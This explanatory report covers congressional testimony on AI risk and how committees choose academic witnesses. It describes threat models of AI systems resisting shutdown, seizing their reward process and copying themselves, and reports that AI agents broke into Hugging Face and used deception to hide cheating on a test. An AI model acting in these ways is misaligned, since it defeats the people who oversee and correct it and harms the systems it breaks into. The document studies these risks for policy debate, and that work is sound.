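- **Loss of control.** A system with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, since it cannot reach the goal once somebody turns it off. If people then try to turn it off, it may resist.

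He said the third route could open in as little as a few years. Engineers normally fix loopholes after someone exploits them, but with a superhuman system they might get only a few chances to do so.

In December 2023 both professors sent statements to a Senate AI Insight Forum on "doomsday scenarios", part of the series that Senator Chuck Schumer had begun that September. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) described two more ways people could lose control of AI. Developers train models with rewards, and a capable system might start to pursue the reward itself and seize control of the process that provides it. People might also give up control gradually, even if no AI tried to take it, as each organisation leaves more decisions to AI to keep up with competitors that already do.

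### What they asked for

The two professors' proposals overlapped heavily. The table combines their July testimony with their December statements.

| Measure | Who asked for it | How it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and registration | Both | Limits who can run powerful systems and lets the government know where they are |
| Proof of safety before release | Both; Bengio also wanted it before full training | Keeps a system off the market until its developer can show that it is safe |
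| Shut-off mechanism | Both | Stops a system, and any copies, once it starts to spread |
| Compulsory recall | Russell | Makes an unpredictable system a threat to its maker's business |
| Public research | Both; Bengio wanted safety spending to match spending on capability | Develops methods of control, and defences for when regulation fails |
| A single federal agency | Both | Can change the rules faster than Congress can pass laws |
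| International agreements | Both; Bengio wanted a treaty and a UN agency like the nuclear one | Stops dangerous work from moving to a country with weaker rules |

The most demanding item was proof of safety. Amodei wanted companies to test new models extensively and to have outsiders test them too. Tests can reveal a system's dangerous behaviours, but passing them does not show that it has none, and Amodei admitted that the science of testing was young. The professors wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, as drug companies do. This was Russell's central recommendation to the December forum (*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, 2023).

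Russell had already conceded in July that nobody knew how to write a rule that would prohibit only the systems that posed an existential risk. He proposed banning specific behaviours that were easier to recognise, such as a system copying itself, breaking into other computers, helping terrorists make biological weapons or defaming real people. He said these "red lines" were necessary but not sufficient to make a system safe. Bengio suggested regulating models according to the computing power used to train them. Computing power is easy to measure, but he noted that the threshold would have to change as developers learned to get more capability from less of it.

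Recalls were meant to give companies a reason to spend their own money on understanding how their AI systems worked. Russell estimated that investors were putting about $10 billion a month into companies trying to build general-purpose AI, and no government agency could match that. But a company that had to withdraw a product until it could show that the fault would never recur might go out of business, so it would have a strong reason to pay for that work. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, liked the idea but said that consumers often ignored recalls, so somebody would have to enforce them.

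In July Russell asked for a "kill switch" that the provider must use if a system replicates itself or breaks into other machines. By December both he and Bengio wanted regulators to be able to trigger a shutdown. Bengio argued that developers might refuse to turn off a profitable system, or might have told it to do harm. A regulator's switch addresses that problem, but does much less about a system that has already copied itself to computers its owners do not know about.

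Criminals would ignore both licensing and recall, so Russell proposed changing the computers themselves. At present they run any program they don't recognise as malicious, and he wanted them to run only programs they could verify as safe. A criminal could not easily build a machine without this check, because the most advanced chips come from a few factories that each cost tens of billions of dollars. Russell called the change "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users.

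Bengio preferred to prepare defences. He proposed several non-profit laboratories in different democracies, under multilateral oversight, to work on safe AI and on ways to counter a rogue system. He wanted more than one in case a government that controlled a superhuman AI stopped being democratic. He also wanted to limit the release of the most powerful models as open source, which lets anyone download and alter them. He had championed open source all his career and still thought it harmless for most software. He wanted a regulator, rather than the company's chief executive, to decide whether to release the few dangerous models this way.

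### Thin evidence and uncertain dates

The July panel included no sceptics, and the senators present did not challenge the basic warning, so the professors raised most of the objections themselves.

Nobody in 2023 had seen an AI system escape human control. Bengio conceded in December that people can be only so confident about dangers researchers have not reproduced in a laboratory. But he said that all the academic work he knew of made catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one", and that the stakes justified acting before the evidence was complete. Some of that work was mathematical, and a proof that something can happen does not show how likely it is. His appeal to the stakes is stronger, since it needs only a probability too high to ignore. Still, a legislator cannot work out from it how much to spend or which products to delay.

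He gave only one figure for the benefits of regulation, telling Blumenthal that the right rules might cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". The figure is hard to use because he did not explain the calculation or give the starting probability. A hundredfold cut would leave one chance in 1,000 if the starting probability were 10%, but one in 100,000 if it were 0.1%.

The predicted dates were based on experts' impressions. Bengio had revised his estimate after ChatGPT surprised him, and Russell reported that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year thought general-purpose AI was closer than they used to. Experts who had misjudged the pace once could do so again. When Blumenthal said that the witnesses all agreed superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", Bengio answered that it could be a few years or a couple of decades, because nobody can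 predict research.

Russell replied to sceptics with a story from physics. In a speech on 11 September 1933, Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech and then thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't show that AI will follow the same course, since many predicted inventions have never arrived.

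Russell's better argument was that it is safer to prepare too early, which wastes some time, than too late, which could be fatal. This argument is strongest if preparation takes little time and money. He denied any real trade-off between safety and innovation, saying that an AI system that harms people is simply bad AI. But a licensing system would also slow down harmless products, and he did not estimate by how much. He did point out that restaurants need about ten permits and that some 50,000 still open in the United States every year.

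Bengio also answered the objection that software cannot hurt anyone in the physical world, or that people could always unplug it. He asked senators to imagine a superhuman program with an internet connection and a bank account. He said it could copy itself to other computers, make money by fraud and pay people to act for it, and he doubted that anyone could guarantee otherwise. His reply is persuasive for a superhuman program, but it leaves open whether and when anyone will build one.

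### The forecasts against the evidence of late 2026

The best-known measure of progress since the hearing is the time horizon, which the testing organisation METR uses to compare models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers first record how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model usually finishes them much faster.

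GPT-4, which OpenAI released four months before the hearing, has a time horizon of about four minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the best public models reached up to 27 hours, about 400 times as long, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks. It estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a slightly shorter doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024.

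The trend is more reliable than any single figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Even if the 27-hour horizon were too long by that factor, it would still be about 12 hours.

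The professors were right to be alarmed by the speed of progress. Several weaknesses that Russell described in 2023 have also disappeared or shrunk. He wrote that language models could not reliably add long numbers and had difficulty devising complex plans. AI agents have since solved the long-standing mathematical problems that Terence Tao described to the House. Russell was describing the models of the day, and he warned against taking comfort from their weaknesses.

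He also predicted that more data and computing power would probably not be enough without new ideas. Bengio thought the missing piece was reasoning and that it might come soon. Progress since then fits both views fairly well. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In his July testimony, Bengio had said governments should strictly regulate or ban reinforcement learning in highly advanced systems until developers had clear evidence of its safety.

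Most of the evidence indicates that human-level AI has not arrived. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

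*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a good reason to doubt that an AI system with a 27-hour horizon can do 27 hours of an employee's ordinary work. METR gives a similar warning because its tasks are tidier than most jobs.

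Bengio's forecast has neither come true nor failed yet. The five years that worried him most end in July 2028, and "a couple of decades" runs to about 2043. A range that wide reflects the uncertainty but makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong. Blumenthal's "couple of years" has already passed.

Shorter-term forecasts have also been difficult, even for specialists with good data. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had guessed in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March a model had reached roughly 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and she thought her guess was much too low. But METR's November figure, measured on a new and harder set of tasks, was 27 hours, close to her January guess.

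The later dates could come sooner if AI systems build more advanced AI, as Bengio warned in December 2023 that they might. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Amodei's company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so Congress cannot check the estimate from the published version. METR also said that much of the redacted material was open to more than one reading.

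Some of the 2023 warnings were about misuse and gave earlier dates. In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told a federal advisory committee that August to expect direct threats to democracy and national security within one to three years. The two to three years that Amodei forecast for biological weapons ended in July 2026. METR's time horizons cannot be used to test either forecast, because its tasks do not cover propaganda or biology.

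They also don't show whether a capable system will turn against its instructions. The nearest evidence on that is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Russell had wanted a compulsory shutdown for certain behaviours, including breaking into other computers. He had also listed deception among the things a system might do to reach a badly chosen goal, and the agents used deception to hide their cheating. They were pursuing a test score, much as his argument would predict. The incident did not reach the outcome he and Bengio feared most, a system that people can no longer stop.

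## Where did the only academic at the May 2023 Senate hearing stand?

Gary Marcus doesn't fit neatly into either group of witnesses. He testified on 16 May 2023 alongside Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, two months before Russell and Bengio addressed the same Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had also founded AI companies, talked mostly about the current and near-term harms of unreliable chatbots. He said little about discrimination, the main subject of earlier academic testimony, and he thought the longer-term dangers were some way off. But he proposed licences, a federal agency and the power to recall AI systems, which were close to the remedies Russell and Bengio proposed.

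### Unreliable chatbots

Marcus mainly objected that chatbots state falsehoods convincingly and that companies had released them to millions of people anyway. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, he told senators that a chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, citing a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. He thought such fabrications would also make true evidence easier to deny. A lawyer had told him that defendants were already starting to dismiss legitimate evidence as made up.

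Marcus worried about medical and psychiatric advice for the same reason. He said an open-source model seemed to have played a role in a person's suicide. He also said that another system, which millions of children could use, had coached a tester posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to lie to her parents about going away with a 31-year-old man. Anyone could repeat that test. The suicide is harder to judge because nobody knows what the person would have done without the chatbot, and Marcus worded that claim cautiously.

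His warning about elections was mostly a forecast. He expected outsiders to spread persuasive lies on a scale never seen before, and chatbots to shift people's opinions without their noticing. As evidence, he cited a newspaper article and a research paper that he said had not yet been peer reviewed.

He spent less time on bias, and his examples concerned slanted answers rather than worse treatment of women or Black people. He said that a chatbot's answers depend on its training data, and that OpenAI had not disclosed what it used for GPT-4, then its newest model. He told Senator Cory Booker that if a few companies shaped people's beliefs with secret data, the result could be "a kind of technocracy combined with oligarchy".

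### How he treated longer-term danger

Near the end of the hearing, Marcus pointed out that the witnesses had hardly discussed long-term risk. "I don't think that's where we are right now," he said, though he wanted regulators to prepare for machines with more influence on the world. He guessed that artificial general intelligence, roughly what Bengio called human-level AI, might be 50 years away. Bengio's estimate in July was much shorter, and 50 years looks too long given how fast AI has improved since. Marcus said AI that substantially improves itself could arrive in two years or in 20.

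Marcus did say he was frightened by one early step towards autonomous AI, an open-source program called Auto-GPT that let a language model use the internet and work with source code. He wanted an outside agency to check such products for security risks before release. His warning has held up well, since OpenAI's far more capable agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Marcus had also signed an open letter that spring calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. When Senator Josh Hawley described it as a moratorium on all AI development, Marcus corrected him, but said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to hold back the release of products to 100 million people or so without outside review. Booker said nobody was going to pause, and Marcus agreed, explaining that he had signed to draw attention to the problems. His signature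 is therefore weak evidence that he shared the fears of signers who expected a catastrophe.

### Three witnesses, three kinds of regulation

Senator Lindsey Graham asked the three witnesses whether they wanted a new agency. Altman and Marcus said yes, but Montgomery said no. Graham told her he could not understand how she could think that about such a transformative technology.

| Question | Marcus | Altman | Montgomery |
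|---|---|---|---|
| New federal agency | Yes, at cabinet level, with an international one too | Yes, with power to grant and withdraw licences | No, use existing regulators; later told Booker she could imagine a need for one |
| Licences | Yes, after a safety review like the one for new drugs | Yes, above a threshold of capability | Potentially, for some tools |
| Independent audits | Yes, before and after release | Yes, against set safety standards | Companies should test high-risk uses themselves and report the results |
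| Scientists' access | Yes, before wide release, with disclosure of training data | Described outside testing that OpenAI had arranged | Companies should publish information on data and performance |

Montgomery argued that Congress should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology. In her written statement, which appears in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), she contrasted a chatbot that recommends restaurants with a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job. The second would face much stricter rules. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that the same general-purpose tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so it is hard to classify by use.

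Altman and Marcus both supported requiring licences, but for different things. Altman wanted to license models based on their capabilities, and he told Hirono that he did not mean current models. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) repeated that licensing was for future generations of the most capable models. Companies could make voluntary commitments until new laws took effect.

In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) treated the number of users as the most important factor in how strictly to regulate an AI release. He compared a large release to a clinical trial. The company would have to argue that its product was safe, and outside experts could demand more data or further safeguards. A small research release would need little more than registration.

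Marcus's proposed rule was better suited to the harms he had described, and Altman's to loss of control. If a chatbot no more capable than GPT-4 gave medical advice to 100 million people, Marcus would have required a safety review. Altman's plan would not have required a licence for that chatbot or for any product OpenAI was then selling. If a company built a far more capable model and ran it only in its own laboratory, Altman's plan would have covered it, because he wanted licences for development as well as release. Marcus's would probably have required only registration. Altman also gave more concrete examples of catastrophic risk than Marcus did, proposing tests of whether a model could copy itself or help create new biological agents.

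Altman and Marcus also differed on liability, though both wanted a new legal framework. Altman wanted to divide responsibility among the developer, the companies building on its model and the users, taking into account whether the developer had banned the harmful use. Marcus wanted companies to be liable for harm they caused indirectly, for instance when someone used their tools to mass-produce misinformation.

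### Where he pressed Altman

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked him what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs and said he was optimistic. Marcus replied that although new technology had always created new jobs, this time might be different. He also told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is".

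Blumenthal let Altman answer. Altman said he feared that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that the technology could go "quite wrong". He did not mention extinction, but two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement about it, which Russell and Bengio also signed.

Marcus also challenged Altman's company, OpenAI. He recalled its promise to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said that seven years later it was largely beholden to Microsoft. When Altman told Hawley that OpenAI did not depend on advertising, Marcus said he did not know what Microsoft had in mind. He also told Booker that Microsoft should have temporarily withdrawn "Sydney", its misbehaving chatbot. Microsoft's decision to keep it available had persuaded him to turn from technical writing to policy.

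Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman said it might slow American industry or burden small companies. Marcus agreed and added the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. He feared rules that would do little except keep out small competitors.

### What senators wanted from him

Ten of the 13 senators who asked questions put at least one to Marcus. Hawley asked about elections, targeted advertising, the pause letter and lawsuits. Amy Klobuchar wanted his support for a bill to give researchers access to social media data, and he said transparency was critical. John Kennedy demanded specific rules in plain English. Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, an agency that could recall products, and money for research into safer AI.

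Many of the other questions were about how to design institutions. When Dick Durbin asked how an international regulator could get its authority, Marcus said that was "probably over my pay grade". He told Chris Coons that global politics was not his specialty and Hirono that he was no expert on licensing schemes. His candour was useful, but a scholar of regulation could have given fuller answers.

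Hawley proposed letting people who had been harmed sue AI companies, arguing that agencies usually ended up serving the industries they regulated. Marcus did not want to rule lawsuits out but said they would make lawyers wealthy and could take a decade. When Hawley asked whether the courts were really slower than Congress, Marcus said that in some ways they were.

After the hearing, Durbin, Blumenthal and Kennedy sent Marcus written questions. He said that companies should train only on copyrighted work whose owners had opted in, and that after perhaps three years, any system that could not identify and pay its sources should be barred from using copyrighted material. Asked how to protect teenagers, he said he saw no way to guarantee their safety around chatbots and that an age limit was worth considering.

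### Who was missing from the panel

Three days after the hearing, CNBC (2023) reported objections from several AI researchers whom the subcommittee had not invited. Meredith Whittaker, who had testified to the House in 2019, said that lawmakers' praise for Altman at times resembled "celebrity worship". Altman had dined with dozens of House members the night before the hearing. At the hearing, Kennedy asked him whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute later said that offering him the job was "not an accountability posture".

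The researchers also said what kinds of witnesses they wanted Congress to hear. West suggested experts on labour and climate. Margaret Mitchell, of Hugging Face, wanted people who audit AI tools. Safiya Umoja Noble, a professor at UCLA, wanted community groups and people harmed by technology. She said that humanists and social scientists had done much of the work to uncover discrimination, but that computer science departments were now getting the research money.

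The transcript supports them on discrimination. Senator Alex Padilla, who spoke longest about fair treatment of different demographic groups, questioned Altman and Montgomery rather than Marcus. Montgomery said more about the subject than Marcus did, and her written statement called for bias testing of AI used in policing. Yet software from her employer, IBM, had done badly on darker-skinned women in the *Gender Shades* audit. On labour, the printed record includes a letter from a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, but senators could not question its writer at the hearing.

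More witnesses of the kind these researchers wanted would also have shown a disagreement with Marcus. Several of the researchers were closer to IBM's position than to his, because they thought the government should concentrate on enforcing existing laws. Mitchell said that a new agency could slow regulation down.

There is still a good case that Marcus acted as an independent critic. Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023) presented him as an expert warning beside "two industry giants". Without him, Altman might have discussed only jobs when asked about his worst fear, and probably nobody else on the panel would have raised OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft. Marcus also argued repeatedly that scientists from outside the companies should test their products. But he softened the effect when he told senators that, from the next seat, Altman's sincerity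 about his fears was "very apparent". Blumenthal, the chairman, had just said that Altman cared deeply, so the panel's only independent witness was endorsing the chairman's good opinion of Altman.

### His later view of the hearing and of Altman

Four weeks after the hearing, Marcus (2023) wrote in the essay *Controlling AI* that it had been in many ways the highlight of his career. He wrote that Altman had told him beforehand about supporting an international AI agency. Marcus replied that Altman should tell the Senate, but never expected him to and was amazed when he did.

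By then Marcus was very worried about regulatory capture. He wrote that companies would not produce the right rules on their own and that scientists, ethicists and representatives of civil society had to take part, which was close to what the panel's critics had said. He still thought Altman was "at least in part sincere" but argued that this did not matter, because Microsoft could reportedly use OpenAI's models as it liked, and only government rules, not one executive's good intentions, could restrain it. His tone had hardened by September 2024, when he published *Taming Silicon Valley*. *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that in the book he accused AI companies of expecting the public to bear the costs of the damage their products did.

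Altman next testified to Congress on 8 May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. He and three other technology executives urged a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called a notable shift in posture for some of them. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. Altman may have meant what he said in 2023 and changed his mind as the politics changed. Either way, Congress had not enacted licensing while he was publicly supporting it.

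## How do committees decide which academics to hear?

The researchers who objected to the May 2023 panel had no right to testify. The committee or subcommittee chair controls the invitations, although the minority party usually gets a witness of its own. Academic testimony to Congress on AI therefore partly reflects which topics chairs wanted to hear about.

### Who chooses the witnesses

Committee staff do most of the searching for witnesses. They identify candidates and often interview them before the chair sends an invitation, according to the Congressional Research Service. Staff can therefore drop an academic after the interview. A checklist from the Congressional Research Service (2026) advises staff to consult committee leaders, executive branch officials and "issue leaders". Committees often look for a range of views, but they may choose witnesses who all hold the same view.

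The minority's formal right to call witnesses dates from the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970. If most of the minority members on a committee ask the chair before a hearing ends, they can call witnesses of their choice on at least one day. The rule is nearly the same in both chambers, except that it does not apply to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

The majority can limit this right. According to the Congressional Research Service, the chair sets the day and decides whether the minority's witnesses appear singly or as a panel. Brookings' *The minority witness rule explained* (2019) points out that a House chair has no hard deadline for holding the extra day, and that the majority can vote to adjourn if it finds the testimony irrelevant.

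Members seldom invoke the rule. Democrats did so in April 2017, and the House Financial Services Committee held a second day of hearings on a financial regulation bill. The rule works mainly as a threat, because a majority that refused to invite any minority witness might have to hold another hearing. The two sides therefore normally negotiate.

Neither chamber's rules set how many witnesses each party gets on an ordinary panel. House panels commonly have three witnesses for the majority and one for the minority, while Senate panels tend to be more even. Some committees have their own rules. The Senate Finance Committee, for example, tells its staff to seek a balance of views early in a hearing and lets every member choose witnesses. If a House minority has only one witness and worries about both discrimination and loss of control, it has to pick one subject or find someone who can cover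 both.

### Which committee claims which part of AI

No committee is in charge of AI as a whole, so each chair ties it to something the committee already oversees, and these subjects call for different experts. When the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee met in June 2023, its Republican chair, Frank Lucas, asked how Congress could support AI innovation that "advances our national interest". At a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), chair John Moolenaar asked whether free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead in AI. Akin Gump's *Congressional AI Hearing Summaries* (2023) reports that the senators who questioned Marcus and Altman were worried about intellectual property, disinformation, consumer privacy, and economic and job security.

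| Committee | Its claim on AI | Witnesses this favours | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Science | Research and technical standards | Scientists and specialists in research policy | Terence Tao, Dewey Murdick |
| House Oversight | How federal agencies buy and use AI | Computer scientists and experts on government | Aleksander Mądry of MIT |
| House and Senate Judiciary | Civil liberties, policing, liability and copyright | Law professors | Barry Friedman, Woodrow Hartzog |
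| Senate Homeland Security | Security threats and the running of government | Both present-harms and catastrophic-risk witnesses | Suresh Venkatasubramanian, Paul Ohm |
| Senate Commerce | Consumer protection and industry | Companies, trade associations and scholars of business | Ramayya Krishnan, a dean at Carnegie Mellon |
| House select committee on China | Competition with the Chinese Communist Party | National security specialists | Hearing of June 2025 |

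The pattern has many exceptions. The Science Committee's remit seems to favour people who build AI, but in 2019, under a Democratic chair, it heard Buolamwini and Whittaker on bias and corporate power. Even Lucas's hearing on innovation included Rumman Chowdhury, then a responsible AI fellow at Harvard, according to Hendrix. In April 2025 a Science subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. Hendrix and Lennett recorded that three of the four witnesses came from think tanks and the other was Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI.

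The Senate Judiciary Committee is a larger exception. Its usual business suits law professors, yet Russell and Bengio gave their warnings about extinction to its subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, wanted to write general rules for AI and used the subcommittee for that purpose, although nothing in its title required a hearing on superhuman machines.

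The Senate Homeland Security Committee also covers governmental affairs, which allowed its chair to hold a hearing in November 2023 on the philosophy of AI, a topic that had little to do with security. Tech Policy Press' *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Margaret Hu, a law professor at William & Mary, saying that "either the law governs AI, or AI governs the law".

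House Oversight has moved in the other direction. In January 2024 its technology subcommittee heard academics from Carnegie Mellon and George Washington University on preparing workers for AI, according to ACTE's *House Oversight and Accountability Committee Holds Hearing on AI and the Workforce* (2024). Two months later it held a hearing called *White House Overreach on AI*. Both subjects fit a committee that oversees the government. But Oversight also held the April 2026 roundtable that turned to existential concerns, according to Carrier Management (2026).

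Jurisdiction therefore explains the official subject of a hearing better than it explains the choice of academic. AI touches so many subjects that a chair with a strong interest can usually find a reason to invite the person he or she wants. The chair of the House select committee on China probably has the least freedom to do this, because that committee has the narrowest remit in the table.

### When committees want analysis and when they want support

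The best evidence on how committees choose witnesses comes from *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022), which draws on the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018. It sorts them into 18 types, including federal officials, universities, think tanks, corporations, labour unions, trade associations and religious bodies. Federal officials were the largest group throughout. Universities and think tanks together supplied about 9% of the witnesses at an average hearing. Competition for places has probably grown, because Congress now hears about a fifth as many witnesses as it did in the late 1970s.

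Ban and her colleagues studied when committees seek "analytical information", which they define as testable claims about a policy. "This software misidentifies one woman in five" is analytical, while a story about being arrested by mistake is not. In House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, they counted words associated with reasoning and fact-finding. Federal officials and witnesses from think tanks and research organisations used the highest proportion of these words, and religious bodies and private citizens used the lowest. The difference is modest. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, a federal official would use about 32 more of these words than a private citizen.

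The method measures vocabulary, so a professor could score well even if all their claims were wrong. It also undervalues some useful evidence. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested, would probably have scored low, but he could tell Congress what happens after a false match, which an error rate doesn't show.

House committees invited a larger share of witnesses from universities, think tanks, federal agencies and corporations when they held hearings on legislative matters without a particular bill in front of them. When they were considering a specific bill, they turned more to unions, trade associations and membership groups, and called a larger and more varied set of witnesses.

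Ban and colleagues explain this by the chair's incentives. Before there is a bill, the chair has not taken a public position and is free to learn. Once there is one, the chair needs to know who will support or oppose it, and wants witnesses who will help make the case. This explanation fits the figures, but the researchers inferred it from who testified and did not ask chairs about their motives. Chairs' preference for corporations at the early stage also suggests that they wanted practical knowledge of an industry as well as research.

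If the pattern holds for AI, academics would have the most influence early, while legislators are still working out what the problem is, and would lose influence to organised interests once Congress turned to the text of a law. This would matter more for catastrophic-risk witnesses, because civil rights groups and unions can make present-harms arguments at a hearing on a bill, while fewer membership organisations exist to speak about loss of control.

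Party politics affects the choice too. When the president and the House majority belonged to different parties, the share of federal officials among witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from universities and think tanks rose by two points, about a fifth of its usual level. The drop in officials was concentrated in subjects the president had stressed in State of the Union speeches, which suggests that the majority did not want to give his staff a platform. House majorities faced a president of the other party in 2019–20 and 2023–24. On this evidence, academics should have been slightly more likely to be invited in those years, though the data end in 2018.

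Until the new Republican majority abolished it in 1995, Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which studied new technologies for committees. Between 1990 and 1995 the House Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee requested 55 reports from it, while the Small Business Committee requested one. After the office closed, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks at the first two committees fell by at least 24% compared with other committees. This third result is surprising, because the two committees might have been expected to call more outside scientists to make up for the loss.

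Ban and her colleagues suggest that the office's staff had helped committees find scientists and judge between them. The House also cut committee staff in 1995, so fewer people were left to do that work. Finding the right professor takes expertise, and a committee that lacks it may fall back on people who are already famous or are promoted by a company or pressure group.

*Hearings on the Hill*, a later book by Ban, Park and You, adds that testimony becomes less analytical as committee members grow further apart ideologically, and more analytical when more members attend and speak.

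### One hearing in full: 8 March 2023

The House Oversight subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation began the new Congress with a hearing on AI, a few hours after a Senate committee held one. Republicans controlled the House, so Nancy Mace of South Carolina chaired the subcommittee. Gerry Connolly of Virginia was the senior Democrat. Mace read an opening statement and then revealed that ChatGPT had written it.

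Six days earlier, the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Announces Hearing Exploring Risks and Rewards Posed by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had named three witnesses: Aleksander Mądry, a computing professor at MIT; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and Scott Crowder, an IBM executive. The committee's web page for the hearing lists a fourth, Merve Hickok, as "Minority Witness".

Hickok ran research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit in Washington, and Mace introduced her only by that job. The University of Michigan School of Information (2023) described her as an intermittent lecturer there, so she was also an academic witness, though a less typical one than Mądry, a full-time professor. Each party had therefore brought an academic, with Mądry invited by the majority and Hickok by the minority.

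The House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023) prints every question. Ten members, five from each party, asked at least one. The table shows which members addressed each witness directly and leaves out answers that a witness volunteered.

| Witness | Invited by | Republicans who asked | Democrats who asked | Main subjects | Written questions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | Majority | Mace, Timmons, Burchett, Burlison, Greene | Connolly, Lynch, Khanna | China, military uses, jobs | Mace and Connolly |
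| Mądry | Majority | Mace, Burchett | Connolly, Mfume, Khanna | Danger to humanity, regulation, privacy, dependence on a few models | Mace and Connolly |
| Crowder | Majority | Timmons, Burchett, Burlison | None | Quantum computing, encryption, work | Mace and Connolly |
| Hickok | Minority | None | Gomez | Racial bias and civil liberties | Connolly only |

Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, asked how Congress could deal with racial bias in AI. Amazon's software had wrongly matched him and 27 other members to police mugshots in the ACLU's test. Hickok replied that automated systems would increasingly feed into one another, so one wrong decision could become the input for the next and shut a person out of credit, work and housing at once. She wanted safeguards from the design stage onwards.

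She had only one other turn, at the end of Stephen Lynch's time, when he noticed that she wanted to add something about education. Tim Burchett, the Republican due to speak next, told the chair to let her answer.

Schmidt's fame probably explains which witnesses members questioned better than party does. The evidence does suggest that Republicans favored the witnesses their own party invited. None of the five Republicans asked Hickok anything, and Mace sent written questions to the other three witnesses but not to her. But the Democrats mostly ignored Hickok too. Three of the five questioned Schmidt, and Connolly used part of his time to ask about the threat from China.

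A much larger study also suggests that party matters, but only to a limited extent. In *C-QUERI*, Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025) trained software on questions from 16,130 hearings held over about two decades. The software identified a speaker's party from the words of a question 59% of the time, eight percentage points better than always guessing the more common party. Its accuracy varied by committee, from little better than chance to more than 70%.

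The witnesses' views did not divide neatly by party either. Mace, the Republican chair, asked Mądry, her own academic witness, whether AI could endanger humanity's existence or whether that was science fiction. He said a scenario like the *Terminator* films did not worry him much. He was more concerned that companies would design chatbots to maximise profit and use, as they had done with social media. He had also named bias, inequality and weakened accountability among AI's risks in his opening statement.

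Schmidt, who isn't an academic, gave the gravest warnings. He described a future war that was over in a millisecond, too fast for a human to make any decisions, and said AI could help create dangerous viruses.

Hickok's written statement went further than her speech. *Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Hickok, 2023) says that AI could amplify risk "to a catastrophic scale" and that waiting for harm to appear might be too late. In it, she urged Congress to hear from people whom facial recognition had misidentified or whom biased software had denied credit and jobs. She also wanted it to hear from technical experts who had warned about racing ahead with untested systems and were calling for an "Algorithmic Safety Bureau". In her five-minute speech, she asked Congress to hear from the public and "those impacted". She left out the technical experts and the catastrophic scale of the risk,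 so members who only listened would have thought she was concerned purely with present harms.

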